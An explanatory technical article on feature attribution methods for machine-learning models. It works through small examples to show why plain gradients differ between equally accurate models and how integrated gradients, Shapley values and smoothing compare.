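# Dividing a model's prediction among its features: why plain gradients are inconsistent and what other decompositions offer

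## What it means to divide a prediction among features

Feature attribution assigns each input of a machine-learning model a number for its part in one of the model's outputs. Researchers apply it to models that nobody can read directly, such as neural networks that classify photographs or estimate a patient's risk of disease. A doctor wants to know what produced a high predicted risk, and a developer wants to know whether the model relies on something irrelevant. The simplest method takes the slope of the output with respect to each input. Slopes are quick to compute, but they can differ greatly between two models that predict equally well, and much later work has tried to find numbers that vary less between such models.

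Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one output number. Each xᵢ is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel or the temperature on a given day. If a model returns several numbers, such as one score per class, attribution methods handle each one separately. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and all other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all d partial derivatives at one input. When used as an attribution, it is called the plain gradient, or a saliency map when drawn over an image.

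Most other methods also need a baseline b, a reference input from which to measure contributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates the baseline by how people assign blame, which is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The baseline might be a black picture for an image, or the average row for a table of measurements. Some methods draw many reference inputs from a distribution instead of using one.

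### The linear case, and why it does not generalise

Suppose the model is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + c. The contribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) call this definition canonical in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. Moving feature i from bᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by exactly this amount whatever the values of the other features, so neither the order of the moves nor the point where the slope is measured matters. The contributions also add up to f(x) − f(b). In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that the five attribution methods they compared coincide when the model is linear.

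Nonlinear models lack these properties. Their slope varies with the input, and the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. If the model responds more strongly to wind on cold days, wind and cold have a joint effect on the prediction, and no coefficient gives each feature's share of it.

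Several definitions extend the linear formula. Integrated gradients multiply each feature's change from the baseline by the average slope along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values average a feature's marginal contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Both reduce to wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) for a linear model, but they can differ for a nonlinear function such as min(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to x₁, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

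### Sensitivity and contribution

Some of the confusion about attribution arises even in linear models. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the capital two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. Suppose the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Of the resulting $115,000, the first investment produced $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper gives the last figure as $1,000, but its own total implies $10,000.) The second investment ranks higher by slope and the first by contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct.

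The slope measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the feature changed a little. The dollar amounts measure contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the feature, compared with its absence. The two also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

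In a nonlinear model, a feature can contribute a lot to the output even where the gradient with respect to that feature is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The max(0, ·) part is the ReLU, a standard building block of many neural networks. At x = 2, measured from a baseline of 0, the single feature is responsible for the whole output of 1, yet the gradient is 0. They conclude that plain gradients violate Sensitivity(a), which requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), gives raw saliency as an example of a method that can meet this requirement, but the function above shows that it does not in general.

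Gradient times input tries to turn sensitivities into contributions by multiplying each partial derivative by the value of its feature. In the linear model with a zero baseline and no constant term, these products are the exact contributions. Elsewhere the method relies on the first-order approximation f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, which uses an all-zero baseline even if the user never chose one. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the effect of this baseline with two networks that give the same outputs, although the inputs to one are shifted by a constant. The plain gradient is the same for both networks, but gradient times input differs. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Kelvin is a shift of this kind.

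The two quantities can be nearly uncorrelated in a trained network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast Lorenz-63, a three-equation system that is a textbook example of chaos. They compared attributions for every pairing of input and output at 500 points. Correlations between plain-gradient measures and those based on gradient times input or related methods ran from −0.08 to 0.02. For magnitudes alone, the correlation rose to 0.35 at most. A three-variable system may not be typical, but correlations this low make it unlikely that the two groups of measures are noisy estimates of the same quantity.

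No single formula can measure both the output's sensitivity to a feature and that feature's contribution to the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) considers piecewise-linear networks and requires a saliency map to depend, within each linear piece, only on that piece's coefficients. No such map can also have attributions that always add up to the change in output from the baseline. The paper calls it counter-intuitive that integrated gradients rank two features differently at different points of a region where the output is 3x₁ + x₂. That would be counter-intuitive for a measure of sensitivity, but a contribution measured from a distant baseline has to reflect how the function behaves between the baseline and the input, which the local coefficients do not contain.

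### Where gradient saliency came from

Gradient explanations began as a measure of sensitivity. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the local gradient of the predicted class probability. Its main test used a model that predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations, from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had positive gradients across the test compounds, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. The paper also noted that the gradient is zero where the class probability peaks and uninformative where the probability is flat.

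Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers and credited the earlier work. They started with a linear score and wrote that the size of each coefficient defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the given image with a first-order Taylor expansion, whose coefficients are the gradient. They then drew the absolute values of the gradient as a map. This takes only one backward pass through the network, which helps explain the method's appeal.

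The ambiguity is already present in the linear model that Simonyan and colleagues start from, because the size of a coefficient doesn't measure how much a pixel contributed. They correctly described their map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, but added that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. A localisation procedure built on the maps, without any training on object positions, reached 46.4% error in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This result gives their expectation some support, but locating an object is a different task from dividing a score among pixels.

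### A function small enough to check by hand

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use an example that will serve for the rest of the discussion:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so there are 3 units to divide. The partial derivatives are 1, 2x₃ and 2x₂, so the gradient at the input is (1, 2, 2). Since every feature equals 1, gradient times input is also (1, 2, 2), and its entries sum to 5.

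The surplus comes from the product. Setting x₂ to zero wipes out the whole term 2x₂x₃, and so does setting x₃ to zero. Each of the two features therefore gets credit for the full 2 units, and the sum counts them twice. (A product of three features would enter three times.)

Switching the features on one by one does not settle the division either, because the credit depends on the order. Switching on x₂ before x₃ leaves the output unchanged, and switching on x₃ then raises it by 2. In the reverse order, x₂ produces the increase. Shapley values average over all the orders, which gives (1, 1, 1). Sivill and Flach accept this as an account of contributions but consider it misleading about the model, because changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. They are right that a feature's contribution is not the same as the model's sensitivity to it.

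No choice of three numbers would remove the difficulty, because one number per feature cannot fully represent an interaction. Suppose the numbers for any group of features had to sum to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. Removing x₂ alone lowers the output by 2, removing x₃ alone lowers it by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. No two numbers can each equal 2 and also sum to 2. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the five methods they studied, the sums are correct for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

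The example also gives concrete meaning to four terms.

A main effect is a part of the function that depends on one feature alone, here x₁. An interaction is a part that depends on several features jointly and that no sum of parts with fewer features can reproduce. The term 2x₂x₃ is an interaction because raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds nothing when x₃ = 0 and 2 when x₃ = 1, whereas in any sum g(x₂) + h(x₃) it would add the same amount at every value of x₃. Interaction is a property of the function. Butler and colleagues stress that it does not refer to correlation between the features, and x₂ and x₃ could be statistically independent. The split between main effects and interactions depends on the reference point. If the features are measured from ½ instead of 0, the same product equals ½ + (x₂ − ½) + (x₃ − ½) + 2(x₂ − ½)(x₃ − ½), which includes the main effects x₂ − ½ and x₃ − ½.

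Completeness requires attributions to sum to f(x) − f(b), which is 3 in this case. The plain gradient fails this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check on the accounting, most useful where the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. Completeness alone does not determine the attributions, since (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0) all satisfy it. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With (0, 1, 0) as the baseline, the total is still 3, but x₂ no longer differs from its baseline value, so both integrated gradients and Shapley values give the 2 units to x₃. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case with the function x₁x₂ and conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

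Implementation invariance requires that two models computing the same function receive the same attributions. For example, rewriting 2x₂x₃ as ½[(x₂ + x₃)² − (x₂ − x₃)²] leaves every output unchanged. It also leaves the gradient unchanged, because the gradient depends only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, can give different attributions for equivalent networks. This happens because they replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the Shapley-based method SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, both meet the requirement.

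### Three kinds of inconsistency

People who call attributions inconsistent may have any of three complaints in mind, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

Two methods can disagree about the same model at the same input. For f at (1, 1, 1), the plain gradient is (1, 2, 2) and the Shapley values are (1, 1, 1). These differ because the gradient measures sensitivities, while the Shapley values measure contributions. The disagreement over min(x₁, x₂) is harder to resolve, because both methods there measure contributions from the same baseline and satisfy completeness.

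A single method can also give different answers at nearby inputs to the same model. When the input moves from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0), the gradient of f becomes (1, 0, 2). The entry for x₂ is now zero, while x₃ has the largest slope even though it sits at its baseline value and contributes nothing. This change is gradual and correct, because f does respond less to x₂ as x₃ shrinks. Gradients of ReLU networks can change more abruptly. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has slope 1 at x = 0.99 and slope 0 at x = 1.01, although its output rises only from 0.99 to 1. Sarpong and Commey note that plain gradients in practice fail even continuity, the requirement that small changes in input produce small changes in attribution.

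Finally, one method can give different answers for two models that predict equally well. Suppose every feature in the data is either 0 or 1, and let g = x₁ + 2x₂²x₃. Then x₂² = x₂, so g agrees with f on all eight possible inputs. But the gradient of g at (1, 1, 1) is (1, 4, 2), while that of f is (1, 2, 2). Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because f and g are different functions that disagree at x₂ = ½, a value that never occurs in the data. Real models rarely match this perfectly, so researchers use the term Rashomon set for all models whose loss lies within a stated tolerance of the best model found.

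Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions match what a model does when its inputs or internal parts change. For small enough changes, both gradients are perfectly faithful to their own models. Baehrens and colleagues took this view when they asked whether different models would get different explanations, and answered that with direct gradients the explanation follows the given model precisely. For classifiers without a usable gradient, they fitted a smooth substitute to the predicted labels and differentiated that. Two classifiers that agree on every label then receive identical explanations, but those explanations come from the gradient of the substitute, not of either classifier.

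## Proofs that good predictions do not fix the gradient

Two models that compute the same function have the same input gradients, even if their weights differ. So if two models predict equally well but have different gradients, they must compute different functions. These functions typically agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

Gradients with respect to a model's weights can differ even when the model computes the same function. Consider the model y = abx, with weights a and b. The weights (2, 1) and (½, 4) both give y = 2x, so the input gradient is 2 either way. But the derivative with respect to a is bx, which equals x for the first pair of weights and 4x for the second. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) applied the same kind of rescaling to the attention heads of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Rescaling one sentiment classifier changed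 none of its predictions, but it changed which 22 heads were chosen for removal based on the size of their weight gradients. The two lists differed in four heads. Removing the heads on one list left the classifier 94.84% accurate, and removing those on the other left it 50.92% accurate.

### Models that agree on all the data

Return to f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, and suppose that x₂ and x₃ are always equal in the data and always either 0 or 1. Two switches wired together would produce such data. Now compare f with two linear models (g is a new function here, not the one in the previous section):

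g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

h = x₁ + 2x₂

When both switches are off, all three models return x₁. When both are on, all three return x₁ + 2. They therefore have the same error on any training or test set, but their gradients differ, and so do their outputs when only one switch is on.

| Model | Gradient at (1, 1, 1) | Output at (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| f | (1, 2, 2) | 1 |
| g | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| h | (1, 2, 0) | 3 |

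Judging by the gradients, x₃ is irrelevant in h, but in f it matters as much as x₂ and twice as much as x₁. Each conclusion is correct for its model. The data contain no information about what happens when x₂ and x₃ differ.

The data also contain no information about values between 0 and 1. Suppose the switches were dials that always turned together but could stop anywhere. At ½, f adds ½ to x₁ while g and h add 1, so the data could now rule out either f or both g and h. They still could not separate g from h. In each of these, the slopes for x₂ and x₃ sum to 2, the rate at which the output rises as the dials turn together. In general, if the data vary continuously in some direction, smooth models that fit them exactly must have the same slope in that direction, but their slopes can be anything in directions in which the data never vary.

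Even near-perfect agreement between two models' outputs at every input does not determine the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* by adding a small, high-frequency wave to a model's loss. In one dimension, the wave ε sin(mx) never exceeds ε, but its slope reaches εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by as much as 10.

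A limit on curvature rules out such waves. Suppose the difference between two functions on the number line never exceeds ε, and the slope of that difference changes by at most K per unit of x. Then their slopes can differ by at most √(2εK), because a steeper difference would exceed ε before it could level off. For ε = 0.001 and K = 1, that is about 0.04. Good predictions do constrain the gradient if the models are smooth and agree over a whole region, but good results on a test set do not guarantee either condition.

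### Why the random seed survives training

One might hope that training always picks the same model out of those that fit. Linear regression with a duplicated feature is the simplest case where it does not. Let the model be ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, let x₂ = x₃ in every row of the data, and let the true outcome be y = x₁ + 2x₂. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With the mean squared error over n rows as the loss L, the derivatives for the two duplicated features are

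∂L/∂w₂ = (2/n) Σ (ŷ − y)x₂

∂L/∂w₃ = (2/n) Σ (ŷ − y)x₃

These are equal because x₂ = x₃ in every row. Every step therefore changes w₂ and w₃ by the same amount, so w₂ − w₃ keeps its initial value throughout training. The data determine only the sum w₂ + w₃, which converges to 2. If the initial difference is δ, the final weights are w₂ = 1 + δ/2 and w₃ = 1 − δ/2.

Suppose one random seed sets (w₂, w₃) to (0.3, −0.1) and another sets them to (−0.5, 0.7). The initial differences w₂ − w₃ are 0.4 and −1.2, so training ends at (1.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.6). Both models fit the data perfectly, but x₂ has the larger slope in the first and x₃ in the second. A start at (0, 0) leads to g, and a start at (1, −1) leads to h. More data of the same kind, longer training, small random batches or the Adam optimiser would not remove this dependence on the starting values, because the two weights would still receive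 identical gradients at every step.

Weight decay removes the difference. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so w₂ − w₃ shrinks by that fraction too. At 0.1% per step, an initial difference of 0.4 falls to 0.15 after 1,000 steps and to 0.003 after 5,000. Both seeds end close to g, with weights slightly below 1 because the decay also reduces their sum.

This makes the answer reproducible, but the penalty, not the data, determines the choice of g. The choice also depends on the units. If someone records x₃ in units ten times smaller, so its values are ten times larger, weak weight decay assigns about 1.98 of the 2 units of output to x₃ and only 0.02 to x₂. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, instead of their squares, would not determine a unique g in the original units, since (1.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.6) have the same penalty.

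The argument carries over to neural networks of any depth. The gradient for a weight between an input and a first-layer unit is an error signal multiplied by that input. Two duplicated inputs therefore produce equal gradients at each first-layer unit, and the initial difference between their weights persists. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, its weights always receive a gradient of zero. Without weight decay they never change, so the network's sensitivity to that pixel still depends on its random initial weights. Real features are seldom exact duplicates, and training does slowly adjust the difference between the weights of near-duplicates. In linear regression, the speed of this adjustment is proportional to the mean squared difference between the features. If the features differ by about 1% of their size, adjusting the difference between their weights takes thousands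 of times as many steps as fitting the sum of the weights.

### Same labels, almost any gradient

A classifier's predictions constrain its gradient even less, because a label depends only on which side of a boundary the score falls. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for classifiers that output +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score. For any such classifier and any unrelated function q that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label, but whose score has the gradient of q everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

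The proof builds the new score by shifting q. In each region that the original classifier labels +1, it adds a constant large enough to make the score positive throughout, and in each region labelled −1, it subtracts a constant large enough to make the score negative throughout. A constant has zero gradient, so these shifts do not change the gradient of q. The shifted pieces do not meet at the boundary, so inside the strip the proof multiplies the score by a factor that falls from 1 at the edge of the strip to 0 at the boundary. This joins the pieces without changing any sign.

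For example, let the original classifier return the sign of a single input x, and let q = sin(10x). Apart from the strip around zero, the new score is sin(10x) + 1.1 for positive x and sin(10x) − 1.1 for negative x. It lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for positive x and between −2.1 and −0.1 for negative x, so every label is unchanged. The original score x has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the new score's slope varies between −10 and 10.

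The theorem preserves labels but not confidence. If a logistic function turns scores into probabilities, a score of 0.1 means a probability of 52%, and training would normally push a correctly labelled point well beyond that. The usual loss functions depend on confidence, so identical predictions do not imply that two models are likely to have similar loss, contrary to what Black and colleagues suggest. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so in general they can only approximate the new score, although Black and colleagues present it as one that such a network can compute. The theorem also does not show that training would find the classifier it proves to exist. That question needs experiments, and in the same paper's experiments, networks retrained from different random seeds did often have gradients that disagreed.

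### Logits and probabilities

For a classifier with several classes, there is a further choice to make: which output to differentiate. The network computes a score z_c for each class c, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Adding the same function q(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(q(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∇q. Suppose a two-class model has logits 2x₁ and x₂, and we add 5x₃ to both. The gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 5), so x₃ now has the largest entry although it has no effect on any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of an individual logit is meaningless on its own. They note that much work on saliency maps, including the original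 maps of Simonyan and colleagues, differentiates individual logits.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed the effect in VGG19, a standard image classifier. They altered every logit by adding ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They then used Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer. In their examples, heatmaps based on logits moved to the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the loss does not depend on the added term. They argue that, for the same reason, something similar could arise unintentionally in ordinary training.

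They recommend differentiating the probabilities. Differentiating the difference between two logits also works, since the added function cancels in z_a − z_b. When the model is confident, the gradient of a probability is much smaller than that of the logit difference. In a two-class model, it is smaller by a factor of p(1 − p), which is about a thousandth at p = 0.999. The gradient of the logit difference does not shrink like this, but the user has to choose a class for comparison, and the attribution then explains, for example, why the model favors "dog" over "wolf". Both options remove the ambiguity of the softmax, but neither helps with f, g and h, which really are different functions of the inputs.

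Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if training constrains them so little. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. The gradient would then show how to make the image more typical of that class, which may differ from what separates the class from others. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks with penalties that improved or worsened this implicit image model. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy fell. Compared with the standard network's gradients, those from the network with the improved image model were better at identifying unimportant pixels, and those from the network with the worsened model were worse.

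The most telling result came from using one network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace for another. Gradients from the network with the improved image model were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels the standard network did not need. This supports the paper's view that a sensible-looking map partly reflects the structure of the images, not just how the particular classifier decides. However, the standard network was more accurate, scoring 78.0% compared with 72.2% for the one with the improved image model.

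### Flat regions

The gradient can also misrepresent a single model, and saturation is the best-known cause. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that multiplying the gradient by the input does not help there, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Saturation can also give equally good models different gradients. If the data contain only the values 0 and 2, the straight line x/2 fits them just as well, but its slope is ½.

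Trained networks saturate as well. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) took 30 random photographs, scaled down their pixel values, and recorded how the internal activations of the image classifier Inception changed. In the deepest layer it plotted, once an image was above 60% of full intensity, the activations pointed in almost the same direction as at full intensity (a cosine distance below 0.01). Most of the change happened at lower intensities, which the plain gradient at the actual image does not measure. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that researchers have proposed integrated gradients as a solution.

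Successful training makes the problem worse for gradients of the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that when a model classifies an example confidently and correctly, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero. Small random influences from training can then easily dominate the gradient.

### Gradients that change between nearby inputs

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. The gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border, where some unit switches on or off. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so deeper networks can have many more jumps.

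Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how similar the gradients at two inputs are in a network with random initial weights. They first plotted the slope of small networks that take one number and return one number, at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

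They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over the paths through the network whose units are all active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The weights are random with mean zero, so the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, and two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. In a typical layer, half the units are active for a given input, but only a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Each layer therefore halves the correlation, leaving 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

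Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay because they provide a path that is open for every input. The correlation becomes (3/4)^L for L layers, or about 0.06 for ten. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard range, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. Scaling down each layer's own contribution helps further. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when they scale these contributions by 0.1, compared with practically zero without skip connections. Untrained image networks with up to 50 layers followed the same pattern on real photographs.

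These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. They wanted to explain why deep networks are hard to train, not to assess saliency maps. However, *SmoothGrad* (2017) provides some evidence from trained image classifiers. It followed the partial derivatives for a single pixel while moving slowly away from an image, and found that they fluctuated rapidly. It notes that ordinary training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly.

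Smooth functions have a milder version of the same problem. If the input moves by a small vector δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For f, the only nonzero entries of H are the two that pair x₂ with x₃, and both equal 2. Lowering x₃ by 0.1 therefore lowers the slope for x₂ by 0.2. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) use this approximation in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* to explain why gradients are especially unstable for images. An image has so many pixels that changes too small to notice in each one can add up to a large change in the gradient.

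They tested three methods on 512 photographs that a trained network classified correctly. After they randomly added or subtracted 8 units from each pixel value, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size disrupted the maps far more, and one moved the emphasis from a truck to a cloud above it. The predicted label stayed the same throughout. Integrated gradients were the most robust of the three methods, but they could still be disrupted. The random changes mostly affected local detail and did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so the maps would look more stable to a viewer than the 30% figure suggests.

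Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made one image's attribution map look like another's. They searched for a small change to the image that brought its map close to the target map and kept the network's outputs nearly constant. This worked for six attribution methods, each tested on 100 images. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

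Their geometric explanation starts from the surface formed by all inputs with the same output as the original image. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface were flat, moving along it would never change the gradient's direction. On a curved surface, the direction can change by at most the greatest curvature times the distance travelled. At the kinks of a ReLU network the curvature is infinite, so this bound does not restrict how much the direction can change.

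Ghorbani and colleagues argue that these results do not mean the methods are broken. The saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and the network responds differently at the two. This defence is sound if the map is used to measure sensitivity to very small changes. It is weaker if a doctor takes the map as the reason for a diagnosis, because two indistinguishable scans with the same diagnosis would then have different reasons for it.

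### What smoothing repairs

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient over many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average output, so with enough copies the method approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the model. Blurring greatly reduces rapid fluctuations. For the wave 0.001 sin(10,000x), noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 divides the slope by e⁵⁰.

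Dombrowski and colleagues propose an alternative that needs one pass through the network, compared with the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically requires. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), which rounds off the kink. A smaller β gives a rounder curve, and they prove an upper limit, proportional to β, on how fast the gradient can change direction. They use the smoothed network only for attribution and the original one for predictions. With β around 1, this largely undid their own manipulations. The smoothed network's attributions were also much harder to attack directly than the plain gradient, and about as hard as SmoothGrad's. For a network with a single unit, they prove that softplus smoothing is the same as averaging over a particular kind of noise.

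Smoothing does little to fix saturation unless the blur is wide enough to reach the sloping part of the function. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.02. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus with β = 1 gives a slope of 0.27. Multiplying that by the input gives 0.54, well short of the output of 1. More blurring also makes the gradient a less accurate description of how the original model responds to small changes.

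Smoothing also doesn't reconcile models that differ away from the data. g and h each have a constant gradient, so averaging cannot change it. The gradient of f is (1, 2x₃, 2x₂), and zero-mean noise averages out of it. At (1, 1, 1), SmoothGrad with enough copies still returns (1, 2, 2) for f, (1, 1, 1) for g and (1, 2, 0) for h.

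## Integrated gradients and other decompositions measured from a baseline

SmoothGrad averages gradients close to the input, so it can miss a slope further away. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The attributions then add up to the change in output, and some models with different plain gradients have the same attributions.

### Deriving the formula

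Let the point b + t(x − b) move from the baseline b at t = 0 to the input x at t = 1. Feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − bᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

d/dt f(b + t(x − b)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(b). Integrating the right side gives one term per feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

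These terms are the integrated gradients. The two sides are equal, so the derivation also proves completeness. The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole output at x = 2, whereas the plain gradient there is 0.

The proof holds when the path crosses kinks, but not when it runs along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the partial derivatives exist nowhere on the path. Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the programmer writes the maximum. Common packages set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so they give all the credit to x₂ for x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and all of it to x₁ for x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Replacing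 the ReLU with a softplus gives each feature ½ in both cases.

In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, although their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to take more steps if they do not. For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1, 1), the gradient along the path is (1, 2t, 2t), so the exact integrated gradients are (1, 1, 1). A single step gives gradient times input, (1, 2, 2), and 20 steps give (1, 1.05, 1.05).

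Completeness lets users treat the attributions as shares of a total. For example, in a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one prediction's score and all other pairs −3%. They also found a flaw in the architecture of a related network after seeing that several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours.

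The same integral can divide a model's loss instead of its prediction. In *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, Hentschel (2026) uses it to split a classifier's improvement over a constant prediction among the components of its score. He notes that a feature can strongly influence predictions yet add little to accuracy.

### What the averaging removes and what it leaves

The model f agrees with g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and h = x₁ + 2x₂ on all data in which x₂ and x₃ are switches that always have the same value. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the attributions (1, 1, 1) for both f and g, although their plain gradients differ. Along the path from the baseline, the slope of f for each switch rises from 0 to 2, while that of g stays at 1, so the averages are equal. But the attributions for h are still (1, 2, 0), because h equals g + (x₂ − x₃). The extra term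 is zero everywhere on the path, but its slopes are always 1 for x₂ and −1 for x₃, so averaging doesn't change them.

Integrated gradients are linear in the model, so subtracting one model's attributions from another's gives the attributions for the difference between the models. If the models agree at both the input and the baseline, these differences in attribution sum to zero. The two models' attributions must then be identical if only one feature changes from its baseline value, however differently the models behave between the baseline and the input. If several features change, the attributions can differ by any amount, as long as the differences cancel across features.

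Adding the high-frequency wave from the previous section, 0.001 sin(10,000x₂), to f can change the gradient by 10, but it changes the integrated gradients by at most 0.001. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000(x₂ − x₃)) instead changes the integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 11, −9), even though no output changes by more than 0.001. Two models can therefore have nearly identical outputs but very different integrated gradients, although training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case.

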